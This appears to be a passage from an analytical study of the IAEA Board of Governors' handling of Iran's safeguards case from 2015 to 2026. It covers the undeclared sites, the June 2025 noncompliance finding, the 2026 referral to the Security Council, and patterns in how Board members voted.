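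The closure also set a bad example. Iran gave no substantive answers for more than five years after August 2008, altered the Parchin site after inspectors asked to see it, and still had the item closed. Another government with something to hide could reasonably conclude that it can refuse to answer and get the same result. One reply is that Iran suffered for its silence, since it endured years of sanctions and gave up much of its enrichment capacity to end them. But Iran obtained the closure by accepting limits on its current programme, so a state that expected to accept such limits anyway would have little reason to admit to past weapons work as well.

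The Board closed an agenda item but left the IAEA's powers intact. The American ambassador, Henry Ensher, told the Board that nothing in the resolution stopped the agency from pursuing new information, particularly about weapons work. The text supports him. In it, the Board preserves the IAEA's right to verify Iran's compliance with its safeguards agreement and asks the Director General to report any concern at any time.

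The Board could have turned to monitoring the JCPOA while listing the questions Iran had not answered. Iran had long demanded closure and might have rejected this approach, so the six powers may have been right to put the deal first. But they made that choice as negotiators, before they had the evidence, and no Board member opposed it. Politics helped to end the case in Iran's favour.

### The archive Israel took in 2018

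On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs of files on Iran's weapons work. *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington group that opposed the JCPOA, reports that American and British intelligence officials considered the files genuine. Israeli officials estimated that the agents had taken only 20 to 50 per cent of the archive.

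According to FDD, the files indicate that by 2003 Iran had designed a weapon and planned to build five warheads. They also describe a tunnel complex at Parchin, probably for making uranium components, and a plan for an underground test site. If so, Iran had gone well beyond "feasibility and scientific studies". Harvard scholars whom FDD quotes concluded in 2019 that Amano's assessment "was not correct". The files also weaken Joyner's argument that Iran never broke the NPT's ban on making weapons, because he too relied on the view that Iran's work was modest.

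Amano's other conclusions are better supported. The archive is consistent with his finding of a coordinated effort before the end of 2003. FDD argues that the programme then continued in a more dispersed form, citing a 2003 memo in which an Iranian official wrote that the number of staff "will not decrease". The memo is evidence of a plan, and Amano had already concluded that some work continued. A weapon design and a memo from 2003 are also weak evidence of what Iran was doing after 2009.

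The archive most damages Iran's claim that it cooperated in good faith. Under the Road-map, Iran had promised explanations and "related documents", and it told the IAEA that it had never had a coordinated weapons programme, but it held detailed records of one all along. FDD writes that Iran gathered the records from around the country after the JCPOA, apparently to preserve its knowledge, and that some of the files recorded what officials had told inspectors so that officials could keep their stories consistent.

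FDD criticises the IAEA for responding slowly and disclosing little, and suspects that its leaders feared damaging the JCPOA. The agency had good reason to check the files carefully, since they came from a government that wanted the deal to fail, but waiting was also risky. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly about a second warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran, and satellite images suggest that Iran had begun clearing it that summer. Inspectors went there several times in 2019 and found traces of radioactive material, according to press reports that FDD cites. Those visits weaken the suspicion that the IAEA was avoiding the subject, but they do not explain the delay.

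In November 2019 the Board held a special session on processed uranium particles from an undeclared location in Iran, as the American ambassador, Wolcott (2020), recalled in *IAEA Board of Governors Meeting, Agenda Item 3*. Unlike most of the questions the Board had closed in 2015, this one concerned nuclear material, which Iran's safeguards agreement plainly covers. In June 2020 the Board adopted the first in a new series of resolutions on Iran.

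## Iran 2018 to 2026: from undeclared sites to a second report to the Security Council

The new investigation concerned four places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites: Turquzabad, Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian. The IAEA drew up its questions in 2018 and 2019 from all the information it held, which probably included files from the archive Israel had taken. Most of the suspected work dated from 2003 or earlier. The questions led to a noncompliance finding in June 2025 and, after two wars, a report to the Security Council in September 2026.

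### What inspectors found and what Iran answered

In *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) summarise the IAEA's conclusions site by site and sometimes go further than the IAEA did. They wanted the Board to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran gave its answers in a long note, which the IAEA circulated in June 2025 as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

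Turquzabad was the open-air storage site in Tehran that Netanyahu had named at the UN. Satellite images showed shipping containers arriving and leaving between 2010 and 2018, and in 2019 inspectors found particles of man-made uranium there. Iran said the place was a scrapyard among warehouses for food, detergents and tyres, that workers had cut up the containers on site, and that saboteurs had probably planted the uranium. The IAEA rejected this account and concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment there from 2009 to 2018 and then moved it to an unknown place.

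Planted particles would not explain eight years of container traffic, and in June 2025 Iran was still offering to supply documents supporting its sabotage theory "in due course". Sabotage is conceivable, though, since Israeli agents had already broken into one Tehran warehouse.

The IAEA concluded that Iran had run a secret pilot plant at Varamin for uranium conversion, the chemical processing that prepares uranium for enrichment. When Iran closed the plant in late 2003 and 2004, it sorted the equipment by contamination and usefulness and packed it into 13 containers. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at the site in 2020. Iran said it had extracted sodium sulphate there until 2004, when this was no longer economic, but the IAEA found no sodium sulphate. Iran fairly objected that a single poor-quality satellite image was weak evidence that the containers had gone to Turquzabad, but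 that objection would not explain the uranium particles at Varamin.

According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA assessed that Iran carried out four tests with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems at Marivan, an explosives range, in 2003. Iran was also preparing a "cold test", in which engineers fire a complete device with natural or depleted uranium in place of weapon-grade material. The IAEA did not know whether that test took place. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at Marivan in August 2020 but could not enter the control bunker, which Iran later demolished. Iran said the site was a disused mine where it had destroyed faulty munitions, and that scrap-metal scavengers had pulled down a nearby building.

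The IAEA had the least physical evidence from Lavisan-Shian, a former headquarters of the weapons programme. Iran had levelled the site so thoroughly before inspectors arrived in June 2004 that they could take no useful samples. Iran said the city had needed the land for a road. In 2025 the IAEA nevertheless concluded that Iran had machined natural uranium metal there for small neutron sources. An analysis quoted by The Jerusalem Post said Iran had tested such sources at least twice, on 15 February and 3 July 2003. Amano had reached no conclusion on Iran's neutron-source work in 2015.

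A discrepancy in Iran's uranium records supports the IAEA's view of Lavisan-Shian. The agency traced the uranium metal to about 10 kilograms that Iran had made in undeclared experiments at the Jabr Ibn Hayan Laboratories in Tehran between 1995 and 2000. Iran's corrected records later showed that waste from the laboratory contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003 and 2004. The American ambassador told the Board that measurement error could not explain the difference. Iran replied that the material had been under IAEA seal since 2003. Seals can show that nobody removed material after inspectors applied them, but inspectors could seal only the material that Iran presented.

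### Why "no longer outstanding" did not mean "resolved"

In January 2022 the IAEA told Iran that it considered the Lavisan-Shian question "no longer outstanding at that stage". The IAEA (2025) explained that it had taken into account the levelling of the site and the time that had passed. In other words, it had stopped asking because further questions were unlikely to produce new information. By June 2024 the agency had also stopped pursuing Marivan, and the Board was demanding explanations for only two sites.

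Iran described both cases as closed and accused the IAEA of reopening them "under different pretexts", but the agency had never accepted Iran's explanations. In November 2024 the Board noted that the IAEA had not changed its assessment of any of the four sites, and the agency wrote in its 2025 report that "no longer outstanding" did not mean "resolved".

The distinction is sound, but it was easy to misread. The Board had told Iran that the Board would no longer need to act on the issues once the Secretariat could report them as "no longer outstanding". Iran could therefore reasonably have expected Lavisan-Shian and Marivan to be left out of a later finding. The practice also rewards a state for destroying evidence, because levelling a site gives the IAEA a reason to stop asking about it.

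### Five resolutions before the finding

Between 2020 and 2024 the Board adopted five resolutions on these questions. *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (The Iran Primer, 2024) reproduces the fourth, which summarises the first three, and *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (The Iran Primer, 2024) reproduces the fifth.

- In June 2020 the Board called on Iran to cooperate fully and satisfy the IAEA's requests without further delay. Inspectors reached Marivan that August.
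- In June 2022 it expressed "profound concern" that questions about three sites remained open, and blamed "insufficient substantive cooperation by Iran".
- In November 2022 it decided that Iran's cooperation was "essential and urgent", using the power in paragraph 18 of the model agreement that it had used against North Korea.
- In June 2024 it added the missing uranium from the Tehran laboratory, called on Iran to readmit experienced inspectors it had barred, and warned that further failure might require a comprehensive report.
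- In November 2024 it ordered that report, to cover "past and present outstanding issues" and Iran's cooperation, by spring 2025 at the latest.

The sponsors could fairly say that they had escalated slowly and told Iran each time how to stop the process, but they also had a deadline in mind. In June 2024 the American ambassador, Laura Holgate, told the Board that a comprehensive report would be useful before October 2025, when the Security Council could close its consideration of Iran under the JCPOA. In November the sponsors said the report would help the Board decide whether to make a finding under paragraph 19. Diplomatic considerations helped determine the report's timing, although the sponsors did not dictate the IAEA's conclusions.

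Iran complained that the November resolution had spoiled a diplomatic opportunity. Grossi had visited Tehran the week before, and the two sides had discussed stopping the growth of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The E3 said they would welcome such a halt but that Iran would still hold far too much of the material. A cap would also have left the questions about the old sites unanswered.

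### The comprehensive report of May 2025

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, was the report the Board had ordered. Its most important new conclusion was that three of the four sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan, had been part of "an undeclared structured nuclear programme", and that Iran had later stored material or equipment from that programme at the fourth, Turquzabad. The IAEA also had what Albright and colleagues call conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired confidential agency documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask.

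Iran objected that the Board had demanded explanations about two locations in its November resolution, while the agency used nine of its report's 22 pages to discuss four locations. The objection fails because the Board had asked about past as well as present issues.

Iran also argued that the Board had closed these matters in December 2015. That is partly true of Lavisan-Shian and Marivan, because the work there on neutron sources and explosives overlapped with the questions about possible military dimensions. But the Board had kept the IAEA's right to pursue new information, and inspectors found the uranium at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan only after 2015.

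Iran's complaint about sources is harder to dismiss. It said the main conclusions came entirely from documents supplied by Israel, which had sabotaged Iranian facilities and assassinated Iranian scientists. That is false for the uranium evidence, because the inspectors took those samples themselves. It may be largely true of the detailed account of weapons work, especially at Lavisan-Shian, where there were no samples. The Board could safely rely on the evidence that Iran had hidden uranium, but it had less independent support for the IAEA's account of how Iran had used it.

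Iran added that the IAEA had never before raised some of the claims, including those about neutron sources, cylinders of uranium gas at Varamin, and uranium metal. The Board had, however, mentioned the uranium metal experiments in November 2024. If Iran is right about the other claims, it had twelve days to answer them before the Board voted. A fairer procedure would have given it longer, unless the finding depended on older questions.

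### What the Board found on 12 June 2025

The finding did depend on older questions. In the resolution, which the IAEA (2025) published under the same title as the report, the Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to provide "full and timely cooperation" over undeclared material and activities constituted noncompliance under Article XII.C. The Board therefore found Iran in noncompliance for failing to cooperate fully with the investigation, not for building a neutron source or preparing a cold test.

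This was a careful choice because the finding did not depend on the Israeli documents. Inspectors had witnessed Iran's evasions themselves, as they had North Korea's refusals in 1993. The choice also avoided punishing Iran again for a programme that had mostly ended before the 2005 finding. Its drawback is that "full" cooperation is a matter of degree, and Iran could point to meetings, written answers and visits to the sites. But Iran had not credibly explained the uranium or said where the material from Turquzabad had gone, and any reasonable definition of cooperation would require both.

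The preamble contains more serious allegations. The Board noted the IAEA's conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and nuclear-related activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It omitted Marivan, perhaps because the IAEA did not know whether Iran had carried out the planned test with uranium there. The Board also recorded concern about Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium. Iran replied that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment to 60 per cent and that inspectors were monitoring it. Both points are correct, but they do not affect the finding because it did not treat enrichment as a breach.

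The Board made two further findings. Under paragraph 19, it found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. Under Article III.B.4, it found that the agency's inability to give assurances about Iran's programme raised questions within the Security Council's competence. The Board could therefore have reported Iran to the Security Council that day on any of three grounds.

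Instead, the Board said it would address the "timing and content" of the report later, repeating the wording it had used in 2005. In the same resolution, it supported the ongoing talks between the United States and Iran. Albright and colleagues had urged an immediate report, arguing that the 2005 finding had strengthened the IAEA's investigation. As in 2005, the Board decided on the breach first and made the timing of its report to the Security Council depend on diplomacy.

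### Israel's attack the next day

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, writes that the Board's finding "seemed to mark the beginning of a serious escalation" that culminated in the strikes. For anyone who suspects that the Board serves American and Israeli policy, the fact that the strikes followed the finding is the most damaging part of its record.

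Preparations for war were well advanced before the vote. After the attack began, Netanyahu said he had ordered it in November 2024 and originally intended it for April 2025. Before the Board met, the Jerusalem Post wrote that a collapse of the American talks with Iran could lead to an Israeli strike. When the Board voted, the United States was pulling staff out of the Middle East, according to a Reuters story carried by MyJoyOnline.

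The vote and the date of the attack could still be connected. The Board's timetable was public, and Albright and colleagues had mentioned the planned resolution on 6 June. Israel may have waited for a finding it expected, so that it could attack a state the IAEA had just condemned. But if the sponsors had withdrawn the resolution, Israel would still have had its plan and its reasons to attack.

The finding was also a poor justification for an urgent attack, and a government that cited it as proof of an imminent weapon would have misrepresented it. The IAEA had concluded that the structured programme lasted until the early 2000s, and the Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate with inspectors, not that it was currently trying to build a bomb.

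Israel's attack began on 13 June and also disrupted an inspection. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, reports that the IAEA had been due that day to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had just declared. The timing suggests that Israel was not trying to help the agency establish what Iran was doing.

A government that wants to abstain on a future finding can now argue that voting for it might make a war easier to justify. That concern is reasonable even if the 2025 finding did not cause the strikes, but it doesn't affect whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement. If the Board refused to record breaches whenever an enemy might exploit them, it would protect the states with the most dangerous enemies from inspection.

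### Lost access and the return of UN sanctions

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three main enrichment plants, and Iran stopped inspectors from returning to them. The IAEA had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remains at one site (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*), but it cannot say how much survived in total. The dispute, which before the war had been over a few kilograms of old uranium and some missing equipment, now also concerned declared material close to weapons grade that inspectors could no longer inspect.

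In late August 2025 the E3 triggered the JCPOA's snapback procedure, under which UN sanctions return after 30 days unless the Security Council votes to keep them suspended, so a veto cannot stop them. Six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 took effect again on 28 September. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, the E3 cited Iran's violations of the 2015 deal. The Board's finding was not the legal trigger, although it may have made the decision easier to defend.

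On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. By 12 November Iran had taken no steps to carry it out. On 20 November the Board adopted its next resolution, which asked Grossi to report on the locations, quantities and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium, and on Iran's compliance with the restored UN resolutions. In the resolution, the Board recalled the June finding but did not report it to the Security Council (IAEA, 2025). Iran then formally ended the Cairo agreement. Its foreign minister said the resolution had disrupted cooperation, but Iran had called the agreement void before the Board acted.

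A second war began on 28 February 2026, and further strikes hit nuclear facilities. On 10 June the Board adopted another resolution, which demanded access for inspectors. The United States, a co-sponsor, had launched new air strikes on Iran hours earlier, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). These strikes did not change Iran's legal duties, but they made the sponsors' claim to be acting only for the safeguards system harder to believe.

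### What the 2026 report rests on

Accounts of the September 2026 vote give different reasons for it. The Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer linked the referral to uranium traces at undeclared sites. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) described the IAEA's lack of access since the 2025 war immediately after reporting the vote. The Arms Control Association wrote that the Board had found Iran in noncompliance in June 2026 because Iran refused to let inspectors into bombed facilities.

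The Arms Control Association misdates the Board's noncompliance finding. In the June 2026 resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations* (2026), the Board "recalls" that Iran's failures over undeclared material constitute noncompliance, citing its decision of 12 June 2025, but makes no new finding. The 2025 finding cannot have been about bombed facilities because it predates the bombing.

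The Board's concerns did change between the resolutions, however:

| Resolution | Noncompliance | Main demands on Iran | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | New finding, for failing to cooperate since 2019 over undeclared material | Explain the uranium particles, locate the missing material and equipment, give access | Timing and content left for later |
| November 2025 | Recalls the 2025 finding | Account for the enriched uranium, admit inspectors, obey the restored UN resolutions | No report of noncompliance, but Grossi's regular reports go to the Council |
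| June 2026 | Recalls the 2025 finding, regrets that Iran has not remedied it | Give complete information on material and facilities, and access to verify it | Board "will stand ready" to address it |
| September 2026 | Reaffirms the earlier resolutions | Remedy the noncompliance urgently | Iran reported |

In June 2025, the Board's "essential and urgent" demands were about old uranium particles. A year later, it applied that phrase only to Iran's current material and facilities. It also counted Iran's refusal to let inspectors verify its declared uranium as part of Iran's "continued failure to remedy its non-compliance".

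In September the Board asked Grossi to send the new resolution and "the previously adopted resolutions" to the Security Council. Murphy reports that it specifically mentioned those of June 2025 and June 2026. The legal basis for reporting Iran is therefore the 2025 finding about the undeclared sites, and the sponsors told the Board that they were completing the step this finding required. The loss of access better explains why they stopped waiting. The Council received both complaints because the Board also asked Grossi to send his latest report on Iran, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

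Iran's claim that the attacks caused its alleged noncompliance therefore applies only to the loss of access. The Board could have kept the issues clearer by making a separate finding on lost access that explained what Iran could safely have done during a war. The Board would then have had to address the strikes, and two of the resolution's supporters might have accepted doing so more readily than the United States.

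### The Security Council's response

The Security Council met on 27 October 2026. Grossi invited Iran to work with the IAEA "without any further delay" and to provide the access and information the agency needed, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), an AFP report published by Al-Monitor. The report described the referral as largely symbolic.

The Board's 2006 report led to sanctions within eleven months. By 2026 the sponsors already regarded those sanctions as back in force, through a procedure that did not depend on the Board. The Council would therefore have had less to add than in 2006, even without the threat of Russian and Chinese vetoes.

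## How Board members vote, and why

When the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, 23 of its 35 members voted in favour. Less than ten months earlier, only 19 of the same 35 governments had supported a milder resolution. Votes based on evidence should change when the evidence does, whereas votes based on alliances should change mainly when a government's allies or leaders do.

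This is hard to test because lists of how each government voted come from leaks, as the Acronym Institute (2005) notes about the September 2005 vote, and exist for only some later votes.

### Thirteen contested votes

The table gives the Board's main contested votes on North Korea, Syria and Iran. Where the numbers add up to less than 35, some members were absent or could not vote.

| Vote | For, against, abstaining | Share of the Board in favour | Share of votes cast | Against | Abstaining, where reported |
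|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | 28–2–4 | 80% | 93% | China, Libya | India, Pakistan, Syria, Vietnam |
| Iran, September 2005 | 22–1–12 | 63% | 96% | Venezuela | Algeria, Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa, Sri Lanka, Tunisia, Vietnam, Yemen |
| Iran, February 2006 | 27–3–5 | 77% | 90% | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela | Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya, South Africa |
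| Syria, June 2011 | 17–6–11 | 49% | 74% | Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia, Venezuela | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, India, Jordan, Kenya, Niger, Peru, South Africa, Tunisia, Ukraine |
| Iran, June 2020 | 25–2–7 | 71% | 93% | China, Russia | Azerbaijan, India, Mongolia, Niger, Pakistan, South Africa, Thailand |
| Iran, June 2022 | 30–2–3 | 86% | 94% | China, Russia | India, Libya, Pakistan |
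| Iran, November 2022 | 26–2–5 | 74% | 93% | China, Russia | – |
| Iran, June 2024 | 20–2–12 | 57% | 91% | China, Russia | – |
| Iran, November 2024 | 19–3–12 | 54% | 86% | Burkina Faso, China, Russia | – |
| Iran, June 2025 | 19–3–11 | 54% | 86% | Burkina Faso, China, Russia | Algeria, Armenia, Bangladesh, Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Thailand |
| Iran, November 2025 | 19–3–12 | 54% | 86% | China, Niger, Russia | – |
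| Iran, June 2026 | 21–3–10 | 60% | 88% | China, Niger, Russia | – |
| Iran, September 2026 | 23–3–8 | 66% | 88% | China, Niger, Russia | Brazil, Egypt, India, South Africa, Thailand and three others |

The lists for 2005 and 2006 come from Iran Watch, and the one for June 2025 from PanARMENIAN.Net's *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025). Xinhua's *伊朗批评国际原子能机构理事会通过的伊核决议* (2026) names five of the eight governments that abstained in September 2026.

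As after the vote on Syria, both sides can quote an accurate figure for the same result. The 19 votes for the November 2025 resolution were 54 per cent of the Board but 86 per cent of the votes cast. The Iranian Foreign Ministry correctly said that the resolution lacked the support of "nearly half" of the members, since 16 of the 35 did not vote for it, but only three of those 16 voted against it. The ministry thanked the governments that abstained along with those that voted no, as if they had all taken Iran's side.

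Nineteen votes would have been enough even if every other member had voted against. Every other resolution in the table, except the one on Syria, would also have passed in that case. Iran's mission in Vienna called the June 2026 result "a shaky vote", according to Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution*, although support had just risen by two votes.

Iran has probably lost at least one vote because other Board members had not paid their contributions. Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote in June 2025 because they had not paid enough, an AFP story on SpaceWar reported. Venezuela had opposed both earlier resolutions on Iran in 2005 and 2006. If it had also voted against this one, the result would have been 19 to four.

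The voting has a clear alliance pattern. In the four votes on Iran and Syria for which full lists exist (September 2005, February 2006, June 2011 and June 2025), every NATO member on the Board voted in favour, as did Australia, Japan and South Korea. These governments supplied 15 of the 22 votes in favour in September 2005 and 13 of the 19 in June 2025. But it is hard to infer their motives from these votes, because the evidence against Iran and Syria was good and a government that cared only about evidence would have voted the same way. Only a vote on a strong case against a friend, or a weak one against an adversary, would distinguish loyalty to allies from concern for evidence. South Korea could have been a test of the first kind, but the Board never voted on it.

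Iran's complaint about Western "numerical dominance" is easier to check. The IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025) lists the 13 members that the outgoing Board designated for 2025–26. Eight of them voted for the September 2026 resolution, China and Russia voted against, and Brazil, India and South Africa abstained. Of the 22 members that the General Conference elected, 15 voted in favour. Support was slightly higher among elected members (68 per cent) than among designated ones (62 per cent), so the sponsors did not owe their majority to the designated seats.

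### New members or changed minds

About a third of the Board changes every September, so support can rise or fall without any government changing its mind. Ten members left between the September 2005 and February 2006 votes on Iran. Five of them had voted for the September resolution and five had abstained. Of their ten replacements, five voted for the February resolution, three abstained, and Cuba and Syria voted against, so the turnover did not change the number in favour.

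The rise from 22 to 27 yes votes came entirely from five governments that sat on the Board for both votes and switched from abstaining to voting yes: Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen. All 17 continuing members that voted yes the first time did so again. Algeria and South Africa abstained both times.

Iran gave the five a reason to change position when it restarted its centrifuge research in January 2006. The sponsors also made the change easier by dropping the word "non-compliance" and agreeing that the Security Council would wait a month. The Daily Star's *UN nuke body refers Iran issue to SC* (2006) called the text a compromise between American urgency and Russia's demand for more diplomacy. The new evidence, the softer wording and the agreement among the great powers all came within about a month, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

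Support later fell from 30 votes in June 2022 to 19 in November 2024, although Iran had still not explained the uranium at two of the sites. Turnover probably caused part of the fall. Nine of the members that took part in the June 2025 vote left the Board that September, and most had presumably joined in 2023, since elected terms last two years. Only four of the nine voted for the finding. At the November 2022 rate of support, about seven would have.

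Brazil and South Africa were among the 30 members that voted for the June 2022 resolution on Iran, but both abstained in June 2025. In 2022 the sponsors wanted Iran to answer questions, while in 2025 they wanted the Board to find Iran in noncompliance, so a government could consistently support the first resolution and hesitate over the second. The war in Gaza may also have made some developing countries less willing to join Western governments in condemning Iran, though this cannot be inferred from the vote totals.

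The rise from 19 yes votes in November 2025 to 23 in September 2026 is more informative because the Board's membership did not change between the two votes. So at least four governments that had withheld their support in November voted yes in September.

Seventeen governments sponsored the September resolution, three opposed it, one could not vote (presumably Venezuela, as in June), and Xinhua names five that abstained. The other nine members were Colombia, Georgia, Ghana, Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Togo. Six of them must have voted yes and three must have abstained. If all 17 sponsors also voted yes in November, the four extra votes came from these nine.

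Iran had meanwhile given them more reason to vote yes on the evidence, by keeping inspectors out of all its nuclear facilities that summer (UK Government). But it had also attacked two of the nine, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. In March 2026 the Security Council voted 13 to none, with China and Russia abstaining, to condemn Iran's "egregious attacks" on them and five other Arab states (UN News, 2026). A government that Iran has attacked has a reason to vote against it whatever the inspectors report. Neither country's vote on the Board is public, so the increase is weak evidence for either explanation.

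Seven of the members that abstained in June 2025 were still on the Board in September 2026, and at least five of them (Brazil, Egypt, India, South Africa and Thailand) abstained again. Fifteen more months without full inspections did not change their votes, perhaps because American and Israeli bombing had made Iran's refusal easier to excuse.

Ecuador's votes show that a change of government can matter more than new evidence. It voted for the resolutions on Iran in 2005 and 2006. Rafael Correa, a left-wing critic of the United States, became president in 2007, and in 2011 Ecuador opposed resolutions on both Syria and Iran. By June 2025, under a president friendly to Washington, it was voting with the sponsors again. Colombia is a counterexample because it voted for the June 2025 finding under Gustavo Petro, a left-wing president who had quarrelled publicly with Donald Trump that January.

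### The Non-Aligned Movement and Article IV

The Non-Aligned Movement speaks for about 120 mostly developing states and usually delivers a joint statement when the Board discusses Iran. At their Havana summit in September 2006, its members jointly defended every state's right to develop peaceful nuclear energy and choose its own fuel-cycle policy, including enrichment. They wanted the IAEA to settle Iran's case through dialogue, and they insisted on distinguishing a state's legal obligations from the steps it takes voluntarily to build confidence.

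In the talks that followed the 2004 Paris Agreement, the E3 wanted "objective guarantees" that Iran's programme was peaceful and ultimately urged Iran to give up enrichment altogether, according to Langenbach's brief for NTI. Iran answered by citing Article IV of the NPT. Many developing countries had no sympathy for Iran's concealment but did not want the Board to make a voluntary suspension mandatory, because it might later do the same to them.

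Both sides can cite Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which calls the right to peaceful nuclear energy "inalienable" but requires states to exercise it in conformity with the treaty's ban on making or acquiring weapons. The Non-Aligned Movement's appeal to this right is a strong argument against a demand that Iran stop enriching uranium under inspection, but a much weaker one against a finding that Iran hid nuclear material, because no reading of Article IV gives a state the right to use undeclared uranium.

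If Article IV of the NPT were the main concern of Non-Aligned Movement members, they should have found the resolutions of 2020 to 2025 easier to support than those of 2005 and 2006, because the later ones were mostly about uranium at undeclared sites. The June 2022 vote fits this prediction, since only India, Libya and Pakistan abstained. But in June 2025 nine members of the movement abstained, even though the Board did not treat enrichment as a breach.

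Some governments also worry about precedents that go beyond enrichment. Before the June 2024 vote, Iran and seven other governments complained that the sponsors were trying to "micromanage" matters that Iran and the inspectors could settle between them, and that the draft set "a very bad precedent" for safeguards (The Iran Primer). Brazil, which attends the movement's meetings only as an observer, has an interest in such precedents because it enriches uranium and has never accepted the Additional Protocol. It might one day face demands for access that it thinks go too far.

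Argentina's vote casts doubt on this explanation. Argentina has not accepted the Additional Protocol either, it has its own enrichment technology, and it shares a safeguards agreement with Brazil. The two governments therefore had nearly the same legal interests, and they received the same reports from the inspectors. Yet in September 2026 Argentina co-sponsored the resolution and Brazil abstained. Their foreign policies probably explain the difference. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, is close to the United States and Israel, and Argentine courts have long blamed Iran for the 1994 bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires. Argentina had no such grievance against Syria, and it abstained when the Board voted on Syria's case in 2011.

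The movement's common statements do not bind its members when the Board votes. The subtitle of a 2012 book on its nuclear politics by William Potter and Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova, *Principles vs Pragmatism*, describes the difference well. Counting only full members of the movement, the split on Iran was as follows:

| Vote | Members of the movement on the Board | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 14 | 5 |
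| February 2006 | 16 | 8 |
| June 2025 | 14 | 3 |
| September 2026 | 16 | 7 or 8 |

Ecuador, Ghana, India, Peru and Singapore voted for the September 2005 resolution on Iran. China Daily's *IAEA resolution clears way to refer Iran to Security Council* (2005) reported that diplomats saw such votes as a sign of "some support in the developing nations' camp". Singapore also voted for the February 2006 resolution and for the finding on Syria.

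Members of the Non-Aligned Movement have rarely voted against a resolution, and they do not act as a bloc to protect Iran. Abstaining lets a government object to the sponsors' methods without disputing the inspectors' facts or offending either Washington or Tehran.

### India's votes in 2005 and 2006

India's vote in September 2005 is the best-documented case in which a Board member had something to gain from the United States. On 18 July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan to open civilian nuclear trade with India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. Congress had to change American law before that trade could begin. In early September, Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat on the House foreign affairs committee, warned that India would suffer serious consequences if it ignored American concerns about Iran.

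India also had reasons to side with Iran. It was discussing a gas pipeline from Iran through Pakistan, and its left-wing coalition partners wanted an independent foreign policy. It nevertheless voted for the resolution on 24 September.

India voted for a resolution that found Iran noncompliant, although its foreign ministry said India opposed that finding and did not think the situation threatened international peace. The ministry said India supported the resolution because it kept the matter at the IAEA and gave diplomacy more time. Since the finding was the main thing the Board decided that day, this explanation suggests that India did not base its vote on the evidence.

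The same reasoning could not justify the next vote, because its purpose was to send the case to the Security Council. In late January 2006 the American ambassador in New Delhi, David Mulford, told an Indian news agency that the nuclear deal would die in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. India rejected the link, and Washington described the remark as Mulford's personal view. On 4 February India and 26 other governments voted in favour, after what the Indian journalist Siddharth Varadarajan (2006) called "two days of hectic negotiations and debate".

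A year later Stephen Rademaker, who had recently left a senior non-proliferation post at the State Department, said in New Delhi that India's two votes had been "coerced". India maintained that it had judged both resolutions on their merits. It did have its own security interest, since Iran had bought centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan.

India's later votes are evidence about which of these accounts is right. The United States and other nuclear suppliers had approved the deal by October 2008, so American leverage should have weakened from then on. Yet India voted for further resolutions on Iran in November 2009 and November 2011, which suggests that it did not need pressure. Russia and China also voted for those two resolutions. When both have opposed a resolution on Iran or Syria, India has abstained in every case where its vote is known.

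The September 2005 vote is the exception. India voted yes even though Russia and China abstained, at a time when Washington's favour was most valuable to it. Pressure probably decided that vote. India may have needed little pressure to vote yes again in February, because by then all five permanent members of the Security Council supported the resolution. India's vote did not decide either result, and without it the September resolution would still have passed by 21 to one.

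### How Russia and China changed sides

Russia and China have changed position more than any other members. They abstained on the 2005 finding, voted to report Iran in 2006, and supported the Board's resolutions of 2009, 2011 and 2012. Since 2020 they have voted against every resolution on Iran in the table.

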